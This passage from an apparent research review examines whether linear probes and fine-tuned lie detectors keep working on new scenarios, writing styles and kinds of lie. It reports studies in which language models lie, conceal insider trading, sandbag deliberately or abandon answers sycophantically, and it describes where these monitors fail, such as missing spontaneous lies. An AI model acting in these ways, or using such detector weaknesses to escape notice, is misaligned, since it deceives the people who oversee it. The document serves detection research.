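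A more direct check would ask the model the rewritten questions and score the probes only on those it still answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest another check, which takes the activations that hold an intermediate result in the new prompt, inserts them into familiar prompts, and tests whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the model is probably still solving the task in its usual way. Under distribution shift, this method was better than earlier ones at predicting whether answers were correct, with an average AUROC 13.84 per cent higher.

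### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Computer scientists worked out long before truth probes what distance can tell us about transfer. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier trained on labelled data from a source domain and then applied to a target domain with few labels or none. For a frozen probe, the source is its training data and the target is the new test set. They proved that

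ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + λ

The terms have these meanings:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target sentences that the probe h gets wrong.
- D is the divergence between the domains. Take two classifiers of the same type as h, and find how often they disagree with each other on the source and how often on the target. D is twice the largest gap between these rates that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2.
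- λ is the error of the best joint classifier, meaning the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier of this type can reach.

The bound holds because h can be wrong on a target sentence only if the best joint classifier is also wrong or the two disagree. By the definition of D, they disagree at most ½D more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½D gives the bound.

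Suppose a probe errs on 4 per cent of its training topics, D is 0.3, and λ is 0.05. Its error on the new topic is then at most 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.24. If D is 1.8, the bound rises to 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. The probe may still get every sentence right, because a larger distance raises the bound without necessarily raising the error.

D involves only disagreements between classifiers, so a tester can estimate it without knowing which target sentences are true. The usual method is to label every source sentence 0 and every target sentence 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it misassigns a share a of the source and a share b of the target, the estimated distance is

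2(1 − a − b)

A classifier that is wrong about 10 per cent of each domain gives a distance of 1.6, one that performs at chance gives 0, and a perfect one gives 2. The distance can underestimate D because it estimates a simpler divergence that never exceeds D, and because training may not find the best classifier. Using it in the bound could therefore produce a false guarantee.

Ben-David and colleagues tried the method on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, training classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with clothing as the target. Classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing reviews. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. They present the bound as a guide to the shape of the relationship between distance and error, not as a reliable estimate of the error itself.

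For probes, this bound on the error rate would be useless at any realistic scale. The full theorem adds a term for estimating D from samples, which grows with the complexity of the classifier. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations, with 10,000 sentences from each domain and 95 per cent confidence, this term is about 11, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million sentences per domain.

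The tester cannot estimate λ without labelled target data, and anyone with enough of that data could measure the probe's error on it directly. For reviews, Ben-David and colleagues could reasonably assume that λ was negligible, because reviewers praise a saucepan in much the same words as a novel. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that bringing two domains closer together may not help if no single classifier does well on both.

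λ can't be smaller than the error of the best classifier fitted to the target alone. Haller's team estimated something close to that error by training a new probe for each rewriting. The retrained probes' AUROCs fell on noisy text, which suggests that λ was rising. A frozen probe would then have no guarantee on such text, however small D was, whether the cause was the representation or a loss of meaning.

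### Distance and discriminating examples

Ben-David and colleagues did not write about proxies, but their definition of D has a consequence for severity. Let one classifier in the pair follow truth and the other follow a proxy that matched truth perfectly in training. They never disagree on the source, and on the target they disagree on exactly the discriminating examples, which make up a share d of the test. The gap between the two rates is d. Since D is at least twice the gap for any pair,

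d ≤ ½D

provided that a linear classifier on these activations can follow both. So the distance limits how many discriminating examples a test set can contain. At a distance of zero there are none, as with a random split. At the maximum distance of 2, their share for a given proxy can be anything from none to all, because D records the largest gap for any pair of classifiers, and that pair may have nothing to do with the proxy in question. What the tester needs to know is the gap for one particular pair, truth and a live rival, which is close to what Schupbach means by relevant diversity.

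Translating a set of affirmative city sentences into French is a distant but undemanding shift. A language classifier would separate source from target perfectly, so D would be 2. But "Paris est en France" is still true and still joins two associated things. Association matches truth on every sentence, so d is zero. Passing this test would show that a frozen probe doesn't depend on English words, but it could still depend on association.

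A test set can also be demanding while staying close to the training data. If it has 160 sentences like those in training and 40 on which truth and the proxy differ, D is only 0.4 but d is 0.2, and a score of 180 out of 200 would be strong evidence against the proxy. Perplexity doesn't even set a limit of this sort, since negation left it unchanged while making every sentence a discriminating example for association.

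In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) created a small but demanding shift by putting the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before unchanged statements from the True-False dataset. Because the user now expects falsehoods, Ying's team counts a true statement as the lie. A probe that tracks factual truth should therefore rank the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while a probe that tracks the user's expectation should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55.

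The same probes had transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, which are much further apart in subject. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, including the statements with the instruction, so a good joint classifier existed and λ was small. The other probes failed because nothing in their training data favored that classifier.

The size of a disturbance was also a poor guide to how much it would hurt the detector of malicious requests. The bundle of typos lowered its AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925. When David and colleagues instead left one of their 29 source datasets out of training and tested on its clean text, AUROCs for five kinds of probe ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. Typos leave a message in the style of its source. If harmless and malicious messages mostly came from different sources, a probe could separate them by source,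 and testing with typos would do little to reveal this.

Ying and colleagues found a measure of similarity that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For each pair of datasets, they trained a probe on one and tested it on the other. They also computed the cosine similarity between the directions of probes trained on each dataset, weighting each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. Across pairs, this weighted similarity explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 per cent. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it should predict how well one probe can replace the other. It has the same drawback as λ, since the tester needs labelled target data to fit the second probe.

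Using test sentences less like ordinary text also doesn't help test the rival explanation from Cheang and colleagues, that internal states reflect recall rather than truth. They report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) that when a model produced a falsehood from a familiar association, its activations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors missed the falsehood. Typos and stray punctuation probably disrupt both recall and the judgement of truth, so they would do little to separate the two. A familiar falsehood would separate them, but its perplexity may be as low as that of any true statement.

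## Deception probes tested on new scenarios and writing styles

An AI system may hide misconduct in ordinary sentences, without anyone telling it to lie. A deception probe should catch this, but builders usually train probes on lies they instructed the model to tell, because these are easy to collect and label. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether such a probe also works in new scenarios, including some where nobody had told the model to deceive.

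In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on contrasting instructions and on role-play scenarios. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), by Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, describes the usual pair of instructions, in which the model produces the same statement once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a similar method, telling the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world and then adding a sentence from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. If both halves of a pair contain the same statement, a probe can't separate them by topic or wording, but it can learn to detect the instruction.

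Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, describe three of the test scenarios:

- Insider Trading Report: the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- Insider Trading Confirm: the model has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging: the prompt tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others.

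Reported AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gives the highest figure for Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill's team nevertheless cautioned that the probes were not robust enough to be used alone as a defence.

The insider-trading scenarios can expose a probe that only detects orders to be dishonest. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the deception in them as spontaneous, so such a probe would have no order to detect and should score about 0.5. The sandbagging scenario is a much weaker test of this, because its prompt orders the model to underperform on the same tasks on which it deceives.

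A probe might also respond to any situation that invites deception, whether or not the answer is deceptive. Detecting this requires honest and deceptive answers from the same situation. The version of Insider Trading Report that Yoo and Skapars used contains 194 honest answers and 61 deceptive ones, and a probe that detected only the theme of insider trading would score them all alike.

None of these tests would expose a probe that detects denials rather than deception in Insider Trading Confirm, where the lie is a denial and the honest answer is an admission. The tests are also easier than real monitoring because GPT-4o labelled each response honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones. In Insider Trading Report, they dropped 218 of the 473 responses for this reason.

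A high AUROC also does not determine how often a probe raises false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs for Llama 3.3 70B and set its cut-off to flag 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests. On five other datasets, it caught 28 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest answers. On one of these, another set of insider-trading lies, the probe had an AUROC of 0.338 reading the middle layer. A probe with the same kind of training had scored 0.93 reading layer 20. A builder who chose the layer after seeing the results could have reported either success or failure.

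Results were mixed when other people built the deceptive models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team tried to identify models that another had prepared to underperform. Probe scores were clearly raised on a model called Cedar, but in noughts and crosses they tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered on purpose. On another model, Oak, scores did not rise as the team prompted it to sandbag more.

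### Eight writing styles

Kumar varied the style of the answers and kept the task the same. Four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to give a false answer. A probe read the last token of the answer. On held-out questions, its AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

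Kumar then added the same style request to both instructions, using eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers, and Kumar applied the original probe to them without retraining. Its average AUROC was 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than guessing.

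Kumar suggests that the original probe relied on differences in tone between honest and deceptive answers, that a style request overrides these differences, and that larger models follow the request more faithfully. If so, the tone must show up in something other than word choice, because a classifier using only word frequencies scored about 0.55 on the two smaller models and below 0.5 on the two larger ones.

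The original test also contained examples that could separate lying from merely being told to lie. In 29 to 41 per cent of the answers labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but gave the right answer. A probe that detected only whether an answer was false could not distinguish these failed lies from honest answers, so it should score about 0.5 on them. On the largest model, the tested probe scored 0.998 on the failed lies and 1.000 on the successful ones.

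Kumar identified failed lies by checking whether the answer contained the reference answer, a crude method that counted "World War II" as a lie because the reference was "WWII". But the check would have to be wrong about nearly all the failed lies to explain a score of 0.998. The result is therefore strong evidence that the probe detects the model's response to the instruction. Kumar notes that this response might still be an intention to deceive, which would be useful to a monitor, or only a trace of the prompt. The probes already scored above 0.98 in the first fifth of the layers, where Kumar suspects they detect the system prompt.

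Kumar says researchers would need examples of deception that no system prompt had produced to tell intention from a trace of the prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field still lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, and they doubt that role-played deception qualifies. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that deception probes only postpone the work of understanding a model until someone has to validate the probe.

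### Four hypotheses about how deception is encoded

Kumar tested four hypotheses about what the probes detect and fixed the predictions before collecting the data. Under the linear hypothesis, deception has a single direction, so one weighted sum of the activations can detect it everywhere. A probe trained on any deception dataset should then score at least 0.90 on the others, and a probe that uses several dimensions should do no better than a probe that uses one.

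Kumar rejects both parts of this hypothesis. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Reading the activations at the layer that suited the target dataset did not help. Kumar also fitted probes to the activations' principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Probes using only the first component scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while those using five scored at least 0.90.

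Comparing components is poor evidence against a single direction, because the first component is the direction of greatest variation, which may not be the one that best separates honest from deceptive answers. Kumar's full probe is itself a single weighted sum, and it scored at least 0.998. The failures to transfer are better evidence, but they show only that training on one dataset did not find a shared direction. A probe trained on all the datasets together might find one, as it did in Ying and colleagues' experiment.

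The subspace hypothesis holds that different kinds of deception can lie along different directions. To test it, Kumar subtracted each honest activation from its deceptive counterpart and measured how much these differences varied along each principal component. For comparison, Kumar repeated the measurement 1,000 times with the signs of the differences flipped at random. The real differences did not vary significantly more than the flipped ones along any component, for any dataset or model. Kumar still calls the hypothesis weakly supported, because five components had done better than one.

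This test could hardly have had another outcome if each flip reversed a whole difference. Reversing a difference changes the average but not the difference's length along any direction, and principal components normally measure variation around the average. If deception always moves the activations the same way, subtracting the average removes that shared movement from the real data. In the flipped data, the average is close to zero, so the movement counts as variation. The flipped data should therefore vary at least as much as the real data, apart from chance, and a strong deception direction would widen the gap. For the first component, Kumar reports eight ratios of real variation to the threshold from flipped data. All lie between 0.80 and 1.00, which, given this bias, is little evidence for or against a subspace.

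Under the cone hypothesis, deception also has several directions, but the opposite of a deceptive direction does not indicate deception. Kumar considers this inconclusive because the planned tests required at least one significant component.

The entropy hypothesis is that a probe detects the model's uncertainty about its next token, which may be higher when the model lies, instead of deception itself. Entropy measures this uncertainty by how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between probe score and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value. When Kumar removed everything in the activations that correlated with entropy, the AUROC fell by at most 0.004. It should have dropped to about 0.5 if the probe followed only entropy, so this was a severe test of the hypothesis, and Kumar is right to reject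 it.

### Training on several styles

Kumar next trained probes for two of the models on the original answers and on answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), then tested the probes on the other four styles. The table gives average AUROCs on the four test styles.

| | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
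| Probe without styles, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Probe trained on four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The middle row casts doubt on Kumar's conclusion that the collapse of the largest model's probe was entirely due to narrow training data. In the second experiment, the probe trained without the styles already scored 0.921, so training on the styles added only about 0.06. Kumar explains that the probe read layer 34 of this model in the second experiment instead of layer 27. If that is the only difference, most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The choice of layer may have depended on the wider training data, in which case it was part of the repair. Kumar does not explain why, for the smaller model, the score of the probe trained without the styles on robotic answers rose from 0.542 in one experiment to 0.993 in the other.

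The average also includes some styles with little room for improvement. The probes trained without styles already scored 0.998 and 1.000 on childlike answers, and most of the gain came from Shakespearean and sarcastic answers. Eight styles can be split into four for training and four for testing in 70 ways, and Kumar reports only one. Repeating the test with other splits would show whether the result depends on which styles were chosen.

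A new style is a milder test of a probe that has already been trained on several styles. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the proxies a probe might track are fragile and fail in 60 per cent of styles, and the other half are sturdy and fail in 5 per cent. If a probe trained on plain answers tracks one of these proxies, a new style will expose it about 33 per cent of the time. Now suppose the builder trains on four styles, which rules out every proxy that fails in any of them. A fragile proxy remains with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.03, and a sturdy one with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Almost all the remaining proxies are sturdy, so a fifth style would expose a probe that tracks one of them only about 7 per cent of the time.

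But the same figures show that wider training helps, since it removed 58 per cent of the proxies. A builder who wants a working monitor should prefer the repaired probe, but she should not treat its score on a new style as though that style could still expose the fragile proxies. Klein's experiment on surgeons and nurses showed a similar benefit when gender and occupation were no longer correlated in training.

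In Kumar's experiment, adding more writing styles could not rule out the instruction as a proxy for deception, because every deceptive answer followed an order to answer falsely and every honest answer followed an order to be honest, in both training and testing. This is another case of perfect aliasing, so the score of 0.983 is evidence that the probe can separate the two instructions in several writing styles, but not that it would detect a lie nobody ordered. Kumar acknowledges that the repaired probe may simply detect the prompt more robustly.

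The best evidence for training on more varied data comes from tests where the kind of lie changes as well as the wording. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B using six datasets. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. When they trained on five and tested on the sixth, the average was 0.850. In a separate comparison, replacing the instruction pairs used for training with 3,285 of the model's own answers, about half of them lies, raised the average on five datasets outside the training data from 0.778 to 0.878. If the probes had only become less sensitive to style, both tests could have revealed it.

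### Restricting the probe to chosen directions

A builder can limit which directions in the activations a probe may use, rather than add training data. Yoo and Skapars tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, training on the role-play dataset from Goldowsky-Dill's team and testing on the two insider-trading scenarios and sandbagging. Without the restriction, the probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. These scores are far below the 0.96 to 0.999 in the original study, which used other probes and at least one much larger model.

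They then found the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. For each component, they showed a language model the role-play examples at both extremes and had it describe the contrast and rate, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. A probe restricted to those 19 scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging. The restriction made little difference on Insider Trading Confirm.

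The unrestricted probe may have transferred unevenly because its two most important components contrasted denials with admissions. The rating model flagged both as relying on cues such as an explicit "No". The probe did best on Insider Trading Confirm, where denial and deception coincide, and worst when a model deliberately gets a task wrong, which involves no denial. Yoo and Skapars did not test this explanation.

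The three test sets existed before the method, and the rating model was given no examples from them. Yoo and Skapars took the layer from Ying and colleagues' earlier comparison of how well probes transfer. The two higher scores therefore come from a fair test of the selection method, though on only one model and one training set. Yoo and Skapars also used labelled answers from each test scenario to search for the best components, which scored 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. They rightly treat these figures as an upper bound on what selection could achieve, because a builder facing unknown deception would have no such labels.

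Mahadik and Skapars found their directions by having a model play 15 characters, who all answered the same questions. Eight characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, withheld or slanted information, and seven, such as a whistleblower and an archivist, disclosed it. They averaged the activations for each character to get 15 vectors, plus one for the default assistant. The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and limited the probe to the first three principal components of these vectors.

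This restriction improved most transfers from one dataset to another across five deception datasets, with test sets of 40 to 201 examples, but worsened some that had already been good. The datasets came from earlier work, but Mahadik and Skapars explored several families of characters before choosing which to use, and they do not mention separate data for that search. They may have chosen characters partly because those characters did well on the test sets.

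Al Zami and colleagues tried the approach on larger models, mainly with data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four models. They computed a single direction by subtracting the average activation of the honest characters from that of the deceptive ones. One dataset contains lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although it has shown that it knows. At the layer the benchmark uses, the direction scored honest answers in this dataset as more deceptive than the lies, so they added ten characters designed for this kind of lie. The table gives average AUROCs for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

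| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Original characters | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| With ten added characters | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |

Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset of denials was development data, because they designed the new characters after seeing the failure on it. Excluding that dataset hardly changes Llama's score of 0.916, but a probe trained on several datasets together then does equally well. In a comparison planned in advance, they also added random characters to random directions. About one in six of these additions improved the average by as much as their ten new characters had, so the gain may come from having more characters rather than from how the characters were designed.

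On the denials themselves, the new direction mostly tracks wording. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge is enough to rank the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore selected the replies that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. In Llama's middle layer, the direction scored 0.721 on these replies. The normal range for random directions extended up to 0.733, so 0.721 is no evidence that the direction separates lies from honest denials.

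They tested on data that had played no part in the design, a set of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers by Llama released by the UK AI Security Institute. The direction with the added characters had an AUROC of 0.977, and an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs had 0.971, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In an outside lie-detection contest, a detector combining this direction with another for the model's knowledge would have ranked 16th of 30, below the ordinary probe.

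## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie absent from training

Most of the deception tests so far changed the wording or the scenario but kept much the same kind of lie. A stricter procedure is to sort lies into categories, train a detector on some and test it on the others. A builder might train on lies a model was prompted to tell, then test on sandbagging, or on sycophancy, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A detector that has learned only the typical wording or situation of its training lies should do badly on the other categories.

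This test works only if the new kinds of lie differ from those in training in ways that affect the detector, and if the answers labelled as lies really are lies. Researchers have found both conditions hard to meet.

### Sorting lies by subject and motive

In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published *Liars' Bench*, seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers by four models. It later inspired the leaderboard of a lie-detection contest, according to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*. Kretschmar's team count a model as lying if it states something it believes to be false, even if it has no wish to deceive.

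In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) classify the lies in their tests by what the model lies about and why. The model may lie about objective facts, information in the prompt, or its knowledge of itself. It may lie because the prompt encourages it to, because it was directly trained to, or because of its own motivation.

In the Harm Pressure setting of Liars' Bench, a model normally gets a question about hazardous science right but gives a wrong answer when the user mentions a harmful purpose. The model is lying about an objective fact, though nobody asked it to lie. In the Gender Secret setting, researchers trained a model to assume that the user is a man and to deny knowing the user's gender.

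Changing only the subject of the lies, or only the motive, would show which difference makes a detector fail. A detector trained on factual lies that a prompt told the model to tell could be tested on factual lies told without instruction, or on instructed lies about the model itself. But three subjects and three motives make nine combinations, and seven datasets are too few to cover them all. If a dataset differs from the training data in both subject and motive, a failure on it doesn't show which difference mattered.

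*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, summarises the benchmark's results as showing that a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type and a classifier based on follow-up questions both had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of the settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it leaves alone. A detector that flags 30 per cent of lies and clears 98 per cent of honest answers scores 0.64, and guessing scores 0.5. Like ordinary accuracy, balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off used to flag an answer as a lie.

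*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* gives AUROCs for individual kinds of lie on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. Natarajan's team trained the general probe only on the usual pair of honest and dishonest instructions, so all the test datasets contain lies unlike its training data. The team also trained probes on 23 pairs of more specific instructions. Sixteen pairs targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and the other seven were controls.

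| Kind of lie | General probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game, where the prompt asks for a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting a known fact | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The Convincing Game comes from Liars' Bench. The lies about known facts, the repeated lies and the disinformation come from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict its beliefs.

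The general probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a linear probe can detect almost every kind of lie here once it has seen examples. The best specific probes averaged 0.797, but Natarajan's team picked the best one for each dataset after seeing its score on that dataset. The best of 23 probes would probably beat the general one even if matching instructions to the kind of lie made no difference. The team presents 0.797 as a ceiling, and a single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721.

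An overall score can also hide a detector's failure on a rare kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the lies in its test set followed an instruction to deceive. Only 122 of 2,928, or 4 per cent, were spontaneous, and the detector flagged 2 per cent of those. If it detected the instructed lies perfectly and the spontaneous ones no better than chance, its AUROC would still be 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. The study does not treat the missed spontaneous lies as strong evidence that the detector is faulty, because those lies are subtle. But the overall AUROC is almost no use to someone who wants to monitor for spontaneous lies.

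### Training on half of the kinds

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) held out whole categories of lie from training in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model acting as a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it acknowledges when asked neutrally. In another, a chess program chooses a bad move after being threatened in its prompt with deletion for playing too well. In a third, the model picks a wrong answer because it is marked with a star, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

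The detectors were fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, not probes. They were trained to take a conversation and a question such as "Did you lie?" and output A or B. The training set had about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. It covered half of the lie types, and the test set covered the other half.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the original model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a suitable prompt and no training. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 training examples. Combining more datasets in training did not help with new types of lie, but more varied training did help Al Zami and colleagues' probes on new data.

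The 0.70 to 0.75 figure doesn't carry over to probes. Fine-tuning changes the model, so a fine-tuned detector can build new features that fit the training lies, whereas a linear probe can only use features already present in the activations. Hopkins and colleagues limit their negative result to supervised fine-tuning and allow that methods based on a model's internals may do better. One possible reason for the negative result applies mainly to detectors that question the model. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the effect of the star, the model can't report that effect, but a probe reading the activations at the moment of choice might still detect it.

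Natarajan's probes show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of lie. They scored 0.993 or more on a familiar dataset, while the general probe scored 0.689. A high score on the kinds of lie used in training is therefore weak evidence about other kinds, whether the detector is a probe or a fine-tuned model. Deciding which answers are lies is also a problem for both.

### Who decides what a different kind is?

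Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories did. A detector trained on one sort of sycophancy did reasonably well on others, and one trained on a model's denials that it could perform an ASCII task did well on chess sandbagging, which also involves a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. These comparisons come from inspecting pairs of settings, not from a numerical measure of similarity, but they raise a problem for tests that hold out categories, because a held-out category may still resemble the training data on the surface.

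Suppose two of 12 settings share a surface form, such as a claimed inability. If the tester picks six settings at random for training and tests on the rest, the chance that one of the two is in training and the other in the test set is 6/11, or about 55 per cent. In that case, a detector that has learned only to recognise claimed inability will appear to generalise to a new kind of lie.

The way a tester divides settings between training and test can change the average score considerably, even when the detector and the lies stay the same. In an invented example, a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on a new setting that resembles one in training and 0.65 on any other. If two of the six held-out settings resemble a training setting, the average is 0.73. If the tester first groups the settings by surface form and holds out whole groups, so that none resembles a training setting, the average is 0.65.

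The right way to group lies into categories depends on the purpose of the test. Chess sandbagging is a new kind of lie if the worry is that a detector responds to ASCII characters, but not if the worry is that it responds to claims of inability. As with Schupbach's relevant diversity, a new category adds evidence when it separates lying from another feature the detector might plausibly be responding to. A tester who first names that feature can choose categories that separate the two, and a table showing how well the detector transfers between every pair of settings lets readers try their own groupings.

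The similarity between two kinds of lie also depends on the model. Ying and colleagues tested probes on sycophantic lies by asking a model science questions, then asking again with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer, and keeping the cases where the model switched to that answer. Each lie had a control with the same question and biography, but in the control the expert favoured a different answer and the model kept its own. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on this test in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which has had further training to act as an assistant. Sycophantic lies are thus further from the training statements in the chat version than in the base version, although a person sorting lies by motive would put them in the same category for both.

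### Is the answer a lie at all?

Smith and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the examples researchers use to test deception detectors. They are mainly interested in strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome.

The first reason is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because she expects it to change what her opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably does so by reflex, like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

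Role-play is another source of doubt. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its straight posture and then assured the President that everything was secure. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to deceive the audience. Smith and colleagues asked several models how likely they would be to meet such prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues concede that the question may have made the models suspicious.

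A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, whereas the instruction "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought it out of a MASK character. If Gemini has come to believe that it is Qwen, its claim to be Qwen is false but not a lie.

Liars' Bench defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, which removes the need to establish intent. Smith and colleagues think similar difficulties remain, because researchers must still establish what the model believes. They also found a case where the wrong answer looked more like a compromise than a deception. In an early version of Harm Pressure, the user said that a correct answer would help to create a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying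 to disrupt the user's plan. Kretschmar's team have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by specifying whose belief counts. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the statement agrees with the character the model is playing. If the model plays a flat-earther, its claims that the Earth is flat count as lies, whatever it believes while in character. This definition makes the labels much easier to check and suits users who want to be warned of falsehoods from any source. But a probe that passes such a test may detect only a departure from the assistant's usual answers, which is weaker evidence about deceptive intent.

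To find candidate lies, Hopkins and colleagues recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, about 25 per cent of the labels changed. Labels for sycophancy were especially unreliable because a user's opinion can shift a model's answer at random in either direction, and the original method counted every shift towards the user as a lie.

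The reviewed labels are also open to doubt. One of the researchers labelled 65 examples by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with her on 53. GPT-5's instructions were to compare the answer with the available evidence and not to infer intent. They excluded honest mistakes but counted omission, exaggeration and evasion as lying, a much broader definition than stating something the model believes to be false.

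### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a detector scores every real lie above every honest answer. In the test set, a share m of the answers labelled as lies are not lies, and a share k of those labelled honest are lies. To calculate AUROC, we compare one answer of each label. If both labels are right, the detector ranks the pair correctly. If one label is wrong, both answers are really of the same type, so the ranking is a coin toss. If both are wrong, the detector appears to get the pair backwards. Its expected AUROC is therefore

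(1 − m)(1 − k) + ½[m(1 − k) + k(1 − m)] = 1 − (m + k)/2

assuming that a mislabelled answer scores like any other of its true type. If a third of the supposed lies are only role-play and all the honest labels are right, a perfect lie detector scores 0.83.

Cooney and colleagues audited Llama 3.3 70B's Harm Pressure answers by having a model without safety refusals check the dataset's answer key. That model disagreed with the key in 34 per cent of the examples labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The true ceiling may be higher, because a lie depends on what the model believes. If Llama believes a wrong answer in the key and gives a different one, it has still lied.

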